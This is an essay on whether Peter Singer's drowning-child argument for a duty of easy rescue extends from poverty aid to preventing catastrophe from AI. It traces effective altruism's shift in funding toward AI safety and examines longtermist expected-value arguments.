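# Does the duty of easy rescue extend from aid to preventing catastrophe?

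## Singer's argument and the conditions of an easy rescue

An easy rescue is an act that is likely to save someone from grave harm and requires little sacrifice from the rescuer. Nearly everyone accepts a duty of rescue, which makes it wrong to walk past a person in peril whom one could easily help. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries also do wrong when they keep money that could save strangers abroad from dying of poverty. Philosophers have disputed the claim ever since. A further question is whether, by the same reasoning, people must also help prevent catastrophes, especially one that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause.

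### The argument and its two principles

Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when he was a young lecturer at Oxford. By then, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. According to David Edmonds in an essay for the Templeton Foundation, Singer had read about the camps in the *Sunday Times*. The text, reprinted in full in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, opens by comparing the roughly £65 million that all donors had given with the £464 million it would cost to keep the refugees alive for a year.

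Singer did not number the steps of the argument. In order, they are:

1. Suffering and death for want of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. Anyone who can prevent something bad, without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, ought to prevent it.
3. People in affluent countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, and can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
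4. Therefore they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Singer counts a sacrifice as having "comparable moral importance" if it means causing something else about as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to bring about some good of similar weight. A donor therefore need not rob a neighbour to feed a refugee. Singer is a utilitarian, who believes people should act so as to produce the most happiness and the least suffering, but he wanted an argument that other people could accept too. Step 2 requires less than utilitarianism does, since it would require nothing in a world with nothing bad left to prevent.

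Step 2 is Singer's strong principle. He also offered a weaker one, on which we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The *Study Guide* to the essay in an online textbook of utilitarianism takes "significant" to mean weighty or important. On that reading, giving one's own child a good life is morally significant, but having a designer jacket is not, even though its owner enjoys it.

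A budget illustrates the gap between the two principles. Suppose a single person with no dependants takes home $80,000 a year. They spend $30,000 on rent, food, health care and getting to work, and $20,000 on things that matter a good deal to them, such as trips to see old friends, a piano and piano lessons. The remaining $30,000 goes on restaurants, new clothes and a better car than the old one. Under the weak principle, the person must give away the $30,000 they spend on luxuries but may keep the rest. Under the strong principle, they must also give up the trips and the piano, because neither is comparable in moral importance to a life, and then some of the money for rent. They may stop only when giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved, a point Singer accepted is "very near the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee". The strong principle also applies to the person's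 working hours, since Singer concluded that we ought to be working full time to relieve suffering of this kind.

Even then, there are limits to how much people must give. People who wear themselves out help less, and Singer observed that a country giving away 40 per cent of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it gave less than it would at 25 per cent. By the same logic, the person with the piano may keep whatever the salary depends on. Singer's later wording is also a little milder. Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), quotes the version in Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* (2009), which asks whether a sacrifice is "nearly as important" as the harm it prevents. Parents may stop giving when giving more would leave them unable to afford an adequate education for their children.

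Singer thought the strong principle was correct and used the weak one to show how much would follow even from a premise that hardly anyone could reject. Singer wrote that if people acted on the weak principle, the consumer society would slow down and might disappear. In a postscript to the essay, Singer responded to the philosopher John Arthur's objection that Singer never explained what makes something morally significant. Singer conceded that a person could consider fashionable clothes morally significant without being obviously irrational. That person would escape most of the duty, so Singer judged the weak principle too weak.

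### The pond as illustration and as evidence

The shallow pond takes up only a few lines of the essay. Singer states the principle, then illustrates how it applies by describing himself walking past a pond, seeing a child drowning and wading in, getting his clothes muddy. Edmonds calls the pond "merely an illustration" of the argument and notes that it is the part everyone remembers.

Most readers give the pond case a larger role. Koltonski reads Singer's argument as starting from secure convictions about rescue, with the pond as the example. *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* presents the principle as something Singer proposed to capture an intuition about the child. Timmerman also takes the pond to be the main support for step 2, because we are sure that we must save the child and the principle is supposed to be the best explanation of why. Singer's later presentation encourages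 this reading. In his 2009 book, according to Timmerman's page references, the pond appears on page 3 and the argument is set out in premises a dozen pages later.

If the pond case only illustrates Singer's principle, the principle must be plausible on its own, and its terms determine which cases it covers. If the pond case is the evidence for the principle, it supports other principles equally well. For example, people might be required to save those near them, those in a sudden emergency, or anyone at all until they have sacrificed too much in total. All of these principles require saving the child, but they have different implications for nearly every other case.

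The pond case can also support an argument by analogy, which needs no general principle. The University of Colorado's *Singer For Famine Relief*, a set of teaching notes, separates this argument from the deduction in the numbered steps. In the analogy, leaving the child to drown is seriously wrong, and ignoring distant children who are dying is relevantly similar, so ignoring them is also seriously wrong. Anyone who rejects the analogy has to name a difference between the cases and show that it matters. Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, sees the appeal of this approach, because the verdict on the pond is far more convincing than either Singer's principle or the stronger principle that we must always bring about the best outcome, impartially judged.

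The verdict and the principle may even conflict. *Draining the pond* (2020) points out that the strong principle would require a passer-by to let the child drown whenever the money lost in the rescue could save more children elsewhere. This problem arises if the rescue would ruin a suit that could be sold for enough to save two distant lives, though not if it would only muddy the passer-by's trousers. Most people would still say that the person wearing the suit must go in.

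### Duties, good deeds and two kinds of reason

Most people regard a gift to famine relief as supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. They praise the donor but do not condemn the person who buys a new coat instead. Singer's conclusion is unusual because it implies that the person who buys the coat has failed in a duty. Whether that person deserves as much blame as someone who watches a child drown is a separate question. The *Study Guide* suggests not, since ignoring a child in front of one's eyes shows much less concern for others.

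In *The Rules of Rescue*, Theron Pummer distinguishes two kinds of reason that help explain when a rescue is required and when it is optional. A requiring reason counts towards making an act morally required. A permitting reason can make it permissible not to do what the requiring reasons favour. The danger to the child gives the passer-by a requiring reason to wade in. Muddy clothes give a permitting reason to stay out, but a weak one, so the passer-by has a duty to wade in. If the passer-by would lose both legs in the rescue, the requiring reason is as strong as before, since the child's life is worth no less, but the permitting reason is now strong enough to defeat it. It would then be heroic to go in but not wrong to stay out.

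Sinclair notes that, on this scheme, a person who wants to resist Singer's conclusion can either deny that distant poverty creates requiring reasons at all, or accept that it does and cite permitting reasons such as the sacrifice involved. Pummer rejects the first response and thinks the second succeeds only in part, holding that many people must still spend at least a tenth of their time and money on helping others. Sinclair is less sure that distant poverty creates requiring reasons. Someone who leaves the child in the pond has understood the child's plight and walked on anyway. A cyclist who rides past a river without noticing that a five-year-old is about to fall in has not done that kind of wrong, and Sinclair suspects that the ordinary non-donor is often closer to the cyclist.

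### Chances of success

The passer-by at the pond can be almost sure of saving the child, but other ways of helping are less certain to work. The usual way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a $2 lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning $10 million has an expected value of $1, so on this measure it is a bad buy. No ticket actually pays $1, since almost all of them pay nothing and one pays $10 million.

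The same calculation applies to lives. An act that is certain to save one person has an expected value of one life. An act with a one in 100,000 chance of saving a city of a million people has an expected value of ten lives, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

The Colorado notes hold that a passer-by with a fifty-fifty chance of reaching the child in time would still be obliged to try, which seems right. The *Study Guide* gives two tests, within a few lines, for how good the prospects of helping must be. At the pond, one may have to wade in if the *chance* of helping is high enough relative to the sacrifice. For donations, the *expected value* must be high enough. With one child in the water, expected value rises and falls with the chance of helping. The two tests can give different answers when the chance is tiny and the number of people at stake is enormous, which is how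 efforts to prevent a catastrophe are usually described.

### Malaria, AI and the pond

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. AI is one of several things that could cause one, and it has its own philosophical literature. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, provides a framework for examining the argument that AI systems threaten humanity. An AI safety contribution is a donation, a job or a political act meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Someone might pay for research on keeping AI systems under human control, take a job testing them for dangerous behaviour, or press a legislator for stricter rules. Singer's complaint in 1971 also went beyond money. He objected that people had not written to their representatives about Bengal or demonstrated in the streets.

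Step 2 covers "something bad" in general, not just poverty, and extinction presumably qualifies. But it applies only to what is in our power to *prevent*, and one donor to AI safety can at most make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

The pond case has six features that might explain why the duty to rescue is so clear there. Singer's short 1972 description does not include all of them. He added in 2009 that no one else is around, and readers assume for themselves that such emergencies hardly ever happen to them. The table compares the pond with a donation to a malaria charity and a contribution to AI safety, but does not settle whether any of the differences matters morally.

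| Feature of the pond | Malaria donation | AI safety contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Yes, for one gift | Yes for one gift or a letter; no for a change of career |
| Near-certain success | In part: good odds for a large gift to a well-tested charity | No |
| Short distance | No | In part: the donor's own neighbours are among those at risk |
| A living victim in plain sight | Living, but out of sight and unknown to the donor | Many of those at risk are alive, but none is visibly in peril, and others are not yet born |
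| No other rescuer | No | No |
| A single occasion | No | No: the catastrophe could happen only once, but the chance to contribute keeps coming back |

The *Study Guide* puts the cost of saving a life through malaria donations at a few thousand dollars, about the price of the expensive suit that the rescuer ruins in its version of the pond case. The donor never learns which child lived, but the charity can at least count deaths in the places where it works. Nobody can check a contribution to AI safety in this way, because if no catastrophe comes, the contribution may have helped or there may have been nothing to prevent. Unlike the rescuer at the pond, the donor to AI safety also stands to gain personally, since an existential catastrophe would kill or ruin the donor too.

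### Four possible answers

Everyone in this debate except strict libertarians, who think our only duty is to do no harm, agrees that we must rescue the drowning child, but they disagree about how far the duty extends beyond that case.

The duty of easy rescue may cover both aid and preventing catastrophe. On this view, none of the differences in the table cancels the duty, and a small chance of averting an enormous loss can oblige a person to act, just as a good chance of saving one child does.

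The duty of easy rescue may cover aid but not the prevention of catastrophe. The research organisation Rethink Priorities shows the appeal of this answer by asking what one could say to a desperately poor person whose child may die because money shifted from the Against Malaria Foundation to existential risk work. The question draws on contractualism, a moral theory on which our conduct must be justifiable to each person it affects.

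The duty of easy rescue may cover only emergencies. We would then have a duty to save the child drowning in Singer's pond, but no duty, or a different kind of duty, to meet the world's permanent needs. Moen and Sterri (2021) model emergencies as a kind of informal insurance to reconcile common-sense norms about emergencies with a simple moral theory. If the duty is limited to emergencies, it would apply to an AI catastrophe only if that counted as one, and people disagree about whether it does.

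Alternatively, the duty may cover neither aid nor catastrophe prevention in full. Thomson (2021) argues in *Relief from Rescue* that the total sacrifice involved in many small acts of help affects what a person may refuse to do, and Timmerman denies step 2 on similar grounds. On these views, people would still owe something to the distant poor, and perhaps to the prevention of catastrophe as well, but their duty would end long before they ran out of money.

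## How Singer and effective altruists came to take up extinction risk

Singer took up human extinction four decades after his essay on famine. In his main statements on extinction, he recommends efforts to prevent it but does not say that it is wrong to leave them to others. His example of a child drowning in a pond also helped inspire effective altruism, a movement whose largest funder now spends far more on AI than on aid.

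### From famine to extinction

For almost thirty years, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" was read mainly by philosophy students. Singer explained how it reached a wider public in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019), *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*. When Princeton appointed him in 1999, opponents of his views on euthanasia for disabled infants protested, and the publicity led the *New York Times Magazine* to ask him for an article. He chose to write about global poverty. The response to that article and a later one persuaded him to write *The Life You Can Save* (2009), which still held that it is wrong not to give.

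Singer next took up extinction in a short article with two co-authors, *Preventing human extinction* (Beckstead, Singer and Wage, 2013). They put the odds of an asteroid large enough to cause extinction hitting Earth this century at around one in a million. They also listed engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies", but did not name AI. Extinction would kill billions of people, but they thought the loss of all future generations would be by far its worst effect. They asked readers to imagine that the Toba eruption, about 70,000 years ago, had wiped out our ancestors. The deaths at the time would have been trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 100 billion lives that followed.

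Some people reply that nobody is worse off for never having been born. Beckstead and colleagues answered that conceiving a child who will live briefly and in pain is bad for that child. If coming into existence can be bad for someone, they argued, it can also be good.

One sentence in the article resembles the principle behind Singer's pond example: if "we" can reduce the risk of a truly catastrophic outcome at an acceptable cost, "we should do so". But "we" means humanity, and nearly all the examples are things that governments do, such as tracking asteroids, cutting nuclear arsenals and watching for new diseases. The closest thing to a task for an individual is supporting research into the risks. The three authors expressly left open how much to spend and how the cause ranks against helping the global poor.

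Singer's values had changed less than his new subject might suggest. In the 2019 interview he said that in the 1970s he had defended something like a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The philosopher Derek Parfit then published a criticism that Singer could not answer. Singer has been unsure since, with some sympathy for the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing. He therefore had a moral reason to care about extinction long before 2013. The article added a list of particular dangers and possible responses to them.

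Singer mentioned AI in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), his book about effective altruism. A longer version of the passage, credited to his essay *The logic of effective altruism* (2015), starts from a definition by Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea of existential risk. Bostrom was concerned with the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. Singer inferred that, from an impartial point of view, the replacement of our species by conscious machines would not in itself be a catastrophe. For him, what mattered was whether the machines would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including themselves.

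On this view, an AI that killed everyone would still do something terrible, and Singer's 1972 principle would still apply to preventing it. But the vast future whose loss makes extinction so much worse than other disasters might still come about in another form. Anyone who bases a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe on the size of that future has to explain why machines could not have it instead of us.

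### Doubts about reducing the risk from AI

By 2019 Singer accepted the main argument for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great or overriding weight in present choices. He told Wiblin and colleagues that extinction would mean losing the 7.7 billion people then alive and all the lives that would have come later. He was not certain that those later lives should count, but there could be so many that giving them even some weight makes the expected loss enormous.

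He had reservations about work on superintelligent AI because it was "hard to be confident" that anything done now would reduce the risk. With asteroids, by contrast, astronomers can estimate the risk, track the large ones and develop ways to deflect them. Wiblin objected that leading machine learning researchers could surely do better than 50–50 guesses. Singer agreed that some of them should work on the problem, but called this "a relatively modest kind of investment". Some researchers had told him that human-level AI was perhaps fifty years off, in which case people would understand the problem much better in twenty or thirty years. He was more willing to see large sums spent on reducing the risks from asteroids, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

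Singer made similar remarks elsewhere, which a critic collected in the Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* Singer had said that a 1 per cent risk of extinction would "definitely be worth" acting on, but that we did not know enough about AI to divert any funds from existing charities. The critic cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated an 18 per cent chance that the arrival of human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. Singer distrusted the survey because only 31 per cent of those asked had replied and researchers benefit from making their field sound important. The critic replied that the figure could be much lower and still exceed 1 per cent.

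The critic also argued that not knowing how to prevent a disaster is a reason to pay for research. This is a good answer to someone who would fund no research, but it does not show that money should be diverted from malaria nets, since that depends on how likely the research is to succeed.

In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Singer turned from whether work on extinction risk would succeed to how believing in its importance might affect people. Parfit had written that we live at "the hinge of history", the dangerous period before humanity can spread beyond Earth. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had suggested that choices made in this century might determine whether the galaxy is ever populated. Singer granted that this could be true, but warned that every present problem shrinks "to almost nothing" next to such stakes, and that almost any means can then seem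 justified. He recalled how Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of the future to justify atrocities, though he did not suggest that any current longtermist would condone them.

Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people living now or soon. He wrote that helping people out of poverty and into education was "as likely to move things in the right direction" as almost anything else. He gave no evidence for this, and readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. One thought fighting poverty was extremely unlikely to lower the risk of extinction as much as research aimed at AI. Another pointed out that a view can be dangerous to spread and still be true. Both objections seem fair. Singer was advising people on how to reduce the risk, and did not claim that everyone must help.

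Singer defended effective altruism in his newsletter article *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* on 20 October 2026, after the US Department of War announced that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". He retold the story of the pond and wrote that "we are walking past ponds all the time", meaning chances to pay for bed nets and food supplements. He also praised the many effective altruists who have dedicated their lives to AI as a cause, and said that the movement had been right about AI for years, citing recent hacks by AI agents. But he did not apply the pond story to AI, and he added that he was "not an AI doomer" and believed that AI could go well.

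Since 2019, then, Singer had come to take the danger from AI more seriously. He still did not say which kinds of work would reduce it, although that had been his main doubt. His own priorities had not obviously changed either. A month later Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public and made many of its staff rich. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) quotes Singer calling this a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to make an impact on extreme poverty.

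### Why the movement turned to AI

William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, described it to Mounk as the question of how one can do the most good with one's time or money (*William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*). The best-known early answers concerned global health. GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Giving What We Can, which MacAskill co-founded, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. According to *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), hearing about Singer's pond example is a turning point for many young members of the movement.

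Members gave several reasons at the time for taking up AI. In a January 2014 discussion of the subject with two people from AI safety research, Karnofsky said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a wider class than existential risks, and doubted that there was a sharp line between the two (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). Others appealed to the number of people who could live in the future. At a conference in 2015, people told the journalist Dylan Matthews that work on AI risk would be enormously important even if its chance of success were arbitrarily small. Matthews traced such claims to an estimate by Bostrom, quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), of 10<sup>52</sup> possible future lives of a hundred years each.

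Matthews called this reasoning a case of "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a tiny chance of a vast gain outweighs every ordinary good. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, he also thought the work self-serving and self-defeating. Not every effective altruist relied on tiny chances, however. Wiblin, of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, told Singer in 2019 that machine-learning researchers' forecasts for AI's arrival ranged from ten years to a hundred. He wanted some people to work on safety as insurance in case AI came early. That argument requires only a modest probability of early arrival, and the speed of AI progress since then has strengthened it.

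Among later writers, Mounk traces the turn to extinction risk to Parfit and other philosophers, who extended Singer's pond argument from people far away to people in the distant future. On this reasoning, a child who will drown in 3,000 years has the same claim on us as one who is drowning now. Gleiberman is more critical in *Effective Altruism: Doing Transhumanism Better*. She calls the movement a "Trojan horse" through which its leaders and funders present transhumanism, the project of using technology to transcend human limits, as a natural extension of foreign aid.

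Singer had openly recommended something a little like this. He told Wiblin that many people join the animal movement because they love cats and dogs, and later come to care about farm animals, which suffer in far greater numbers. Similarly, people might join effective altruism to help the poor and then hear the arguments about the long-term future. But planning to persuade people by argument is not deception, and members were debating extinction in public by 2013.

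### The money and the careers

By August 2022 outsiders had noticed the change. *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022), a profile of MacAskill, says that the movement "set out to help the global poor" and that his followers "now fret about runaway A.I." Later that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had been one of the movement's main backers, and charities lost grants they had counted on from him.

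The largest funder left was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jacob Davis reports in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that, of its roughly $840 million in grants for 2025, nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18 per cent) to global health and development. Pollard puts the organisation's total giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

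Careers are harder to count. Singer and MacAskill both say that many people have taken jobs in AI safety, but neither gives a number. One indication comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco the month before. That was more than twice as many as had registered from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined.

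The money from Anthropic's flotation could far exceed all the earlier sums. The company sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) sets out where charitable money may come from.

| Source | Estimated value | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| A fund holding 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion, at the price on 23 November | No timetable yet |
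| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching gifts | $76 billion, at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027, or later if the shares sit in donor-advised funds |
| The seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion, at $83 a share | After a lockup of up to a year; the promise is not legally binding |

Estimates of the founders' pledge show how unstable such figures are. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March. By October, Sataua (2026) estimated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that it could be worth about twice as much.

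Nobody knows how much of the money will go to aid and how much to AI safety. The gifts Anthropic has announced so far do not closely fit either category. They include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the first recipients were a food bank, services for homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme. Another $200 million will pay for work on AI's effects on jobs. The company has also given $40 million, which counts as political spending, to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

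### Did the movement abandon the poor?

Davis accepts that malaria nets are a good use of money, but he complains that most of the money now goes elsewhere, much of it to conferences, fellowships and think tanks staffed by other effective altruists. He also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. Effective altruists look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, yet nobody has a sound technical plan for making AI safe, and a company known for AI safety has just been valued at $1.5 trillion.

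The point about neglect is weak. Investors paid that price for a share in Anthropic's profits, so the price is little evidence of how much anyone spends on safety. Davis makes a stronger point when he notes that some safety research, such as training models with human feedback, also makes AI more capable. Such research could hasten the danger it was meant to reduce.

Defenders can reply that the aid never stopped. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. In his October post, Singer credits donors who follow evaluators such as GiveWell with directing $1.4 billion to effective charities, and contrasts them with a US government that has cut foreign aid. The poor can also receive more money even as their share falls, so the 2025 figures alone cannot show that they lost anything.

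Still, money spent on AI safety could have bought bed nets, and whether that is a betrayal depends on what people owe. MacAskill argued for giving abroad rather than at home by asking Mounk's listeners to imagine one child from their own community drowning in one pond and a hundred strangers drowning in another. Those who favour AI safety make the same kind of comparison with far larger numbers of people and far lower chances of success. If the duty of rescue covers both causes, they have chosen one rescue over another, but if it covers only aid, they have neglected a duty in order to do something optional.

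### Closeness to AI companies

A second group of critics objects to the movement's ties with the companies that build AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to these companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". Singer's 2015 remark about conscious machines shows why someone might think it too open to this. The claim that it is too close to the companies rests on personal and financial connections. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, although she and her brother Dario, the chief executive, have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

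The practical worry is that Anthropic's staff will fund the organisations that are supposed to check Anthropic. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem in October 2025, when it said that it provided too large a share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI laboratories.

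In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), the development economist Elizabeth Scharpf argues that promising to give away billions "doesn't excuse reckless greed today". She notes that Anthropic uses more than 90 pages of its share prospectus to warn investors about its risks, including catastrophic ones. If she is right, the pond is the wrong comparison for the company's founders, because the passer-by did not put the child in the water. People who help to create a danger have a stricter duty to remove it, and they cannot fulfil that duty by donating to other causes, such as malaria nets.

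Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, is more hopeful about the same closeness. He told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's newly rich employees spent their money on improving their own industry, since they know that field best.

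## The case that preventing catastrophe is an easy rescue

Some philosophers say that people do wrong when they leave the risk of extinction to others, though Singer never said this. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) argue that we have a duty to work against extinction for much the same reason that we have a duty to save the child in the pond. They support this with figures for how many lives a donation could save.

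### The football and the drowning child

Greaves and colleagues ask what a passer-by must do if a child at the pond only wants her football back. The child would gain more from having the ball than the passer-by would lose in ruined clothes, so wading in would have the best results, but the passer-by does not have to do it. If the child is drowning, the passer-by must wade in, even though this would ruin the same clothes.

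To account for both verdicts, they propose the principle that we must perform the act with the best effects when those effects are much better than the effects of our other options and any extra sacrifice we make is comparatively small. Fetching the ball is only slightly better than leaving it there, so the principle does not require it. Saving the child is required because it is much better than letting her die and means losing only some clothes. The principle applies regardless of how far away the victim is, whether the situation is an emergency, or whether the victim is visible.

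Greaves and colleagues think that preventing pandemics and other threats to humanity is closer to saving the child than to fetching the ball. They argue that this work does many times as much good as the best charities with short-term aims and that supporting it costs the donor little, so we must support it.

"Much better" could mean many times better or better by a large amount. The child's joy might be fifty times as great as the passer-by's annoyance, and most people would still let the passer-by stay dry, so a high ratio cannot be enough, and a lot must also be at stake. Preventing extinction meets this condition, since extinction is an enormous loss by any measure.

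A harder problem is that the principle is about the effects of an act, while the conclusion is about effects "in expectation", and the essay gives no argument for moving from one to the other. The two hardly differ in the pond case, but they differ a great deal for extinction, because a gift whose expected value is thousands of lives will almost certainly save nobody.

### From 100 trillion people to 10,000 lives

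Greaves and colleagues estimate the expected number of future people at 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. They suppose that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting that long and that ten billion people live in each century. Survival to the end would mean 100,000 trillion lives, and 0.1 per cent of that is 100 trillion. The estimate leaves out any chance that humanity settles other planets.

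Next they take Matheny's 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction of one in two million by 100 trillion lives gives 50 million lives, and dividing $20 billion by 50 million gives $400 per life.

For AI, they suppose that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, where a catastrophe makes humanity's future almost worthless. That reduction would be worth a billion lives, at £1 each, so a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 people. According to GiveWell, the best short-term charities that help people save about four lives for the same money.

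The arithmetic is correct, but several of the inputs are assumptions rather than measurements. To be cautious, Greaves and colleagues chose a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years and a population of ten billion people per century. The effect they give for £1 billion spent on AI risk is hypothetical. They also assume that £10,000 would have exactly 1/100,000 of that effect.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) explain where the AI figure comes from in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how much good AI safety work does. In a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI was 5 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill assume a much lower risk, 0.1 per cent over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least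 1 per cent of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. The 1 per cent is their own judgement, and they cite no study for it.

Their paper repeats the calculation for several threats, using three estimates of the expected number of future people. The smallest is again 100 trillion. The middle one requires only a one in a billion chance of settling the whole solar system. The largest allows for settling the galaxy and for conscious machines, and they think any reasonable estimate must be at least this high. The table gives the lives saved, or an equally valuable result, for each $100 spent.

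| Spending | 100 trillion future people | 10<sup>18</sup> future people | 10<sup>24</sup> future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

In the first column, only AI safety does better than malaria nets. The estimate for asteroid work is more than $3 million per life, thousands of times the $400 in the essay with Thornley, although both assume a future of 100 trillion people. Greaves and MacAskill start from a much lower risk. They put the chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres across will hit Earth in the next century at one in 150 million, because surveys have already found most of the big ones. They also assume that such an impact would have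 only a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, and that deflection and preparation would cut that chance by a twentieth.

So on the cautious estimate of the future, the case depends on AI, for which the evidence is thinnest. It still leaves a lot of room for error, because AI safety beats nets by a factor of 4,000 on that estimate. To do as much good as nets, $1 billion would need to lower the risk by only about one in 400 million. An effect that small is hard to rule out, but it is just as hard to find evidence for it. The figures are also five years old. Neglect was an important part of the case, and Greaves and MacAskill reported that the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. That foundation now spends hundreds of millions, so the next dollar may achieve less. But AI has advanced so fast that 0.1 per cent now looks very low as an estimate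 of the danger.

### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill also give a more general version of the argument, which does not depend on any one set of numbers. The paper later appeared in the collection *Essays on longtermism* (2025). The argument has two premises:

1. When a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal prerogatives involved are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
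2. In the most important decisions people face today, all of these conditions hold.

So in those decisions, people ought to choose something close to the best option. If the best options are those that do most for the far future, as the calculations suggest, people ought to choose them. A prerogative is a permission to give one's own interests more weight than an impartial view would, for instance by spending money on oneself.

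Greaves and MacAskill note that the first premise is very similar to Singer's weak principle, which doesn't require people to give up anything morally significant. The new premise is harder to avoid by calling fashionable clothes significant, because a liking for clothes may matter somewhat and still be minor compared with the survival of humanity.

They support the premise with cases where higher stakes change what people may do. Kant held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, and most readers think he ignored how much was at stake. In wartime, people may lose their ordinary freedom to buy luxuries, live with their families or stay out of danger. The condition about prohibitions also partly answers Singer's worry that a vast future could seem to justify any means, because the premise never requires anyone to commit an atrocity.

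The second premise is most convincing when applied to people who have already decided how much to give, or who are choosing between careers that all do some good. Moving a gift from one charity to another requires little sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure what the argument implies about how much people should give. They add that even if morality sets a limit on total sacrifice, most people in rich countries are nowhere near it.

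Some critics reject the first premise because they deny that tiny benefits to a huge number of people add up to a strong reason to act. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier makes almost no difference to any one person's prospects, yet the Briton may have a duty to fight, and the natural explanation is that so much depends on the outcome of the war. In a footnote, they concede that this example does not involve giving up a chance to save many identified people. This difference matters if the alternative to AI safety is aid, but perhaps less than it seems to, since a donor to a malaria charity cannot identify the children it would help either.

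Charlotte Unruh raises a different objection, that the duty of beneficence requires people to help others often enough but leaves them free to choose whom to help and how, even when helping more would require little sacrifice. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers with a variation on the pond case. Someone has a finger on a button that will send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person, and declines to press it because that would not advance music. Nobody would accept that excuse. The essay then adds a second button that supports the arts, and only whichever button is pressed first will work. Some people may now think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the lifeguard button would instead prevent a genocide, choosing the arts is indecent again.

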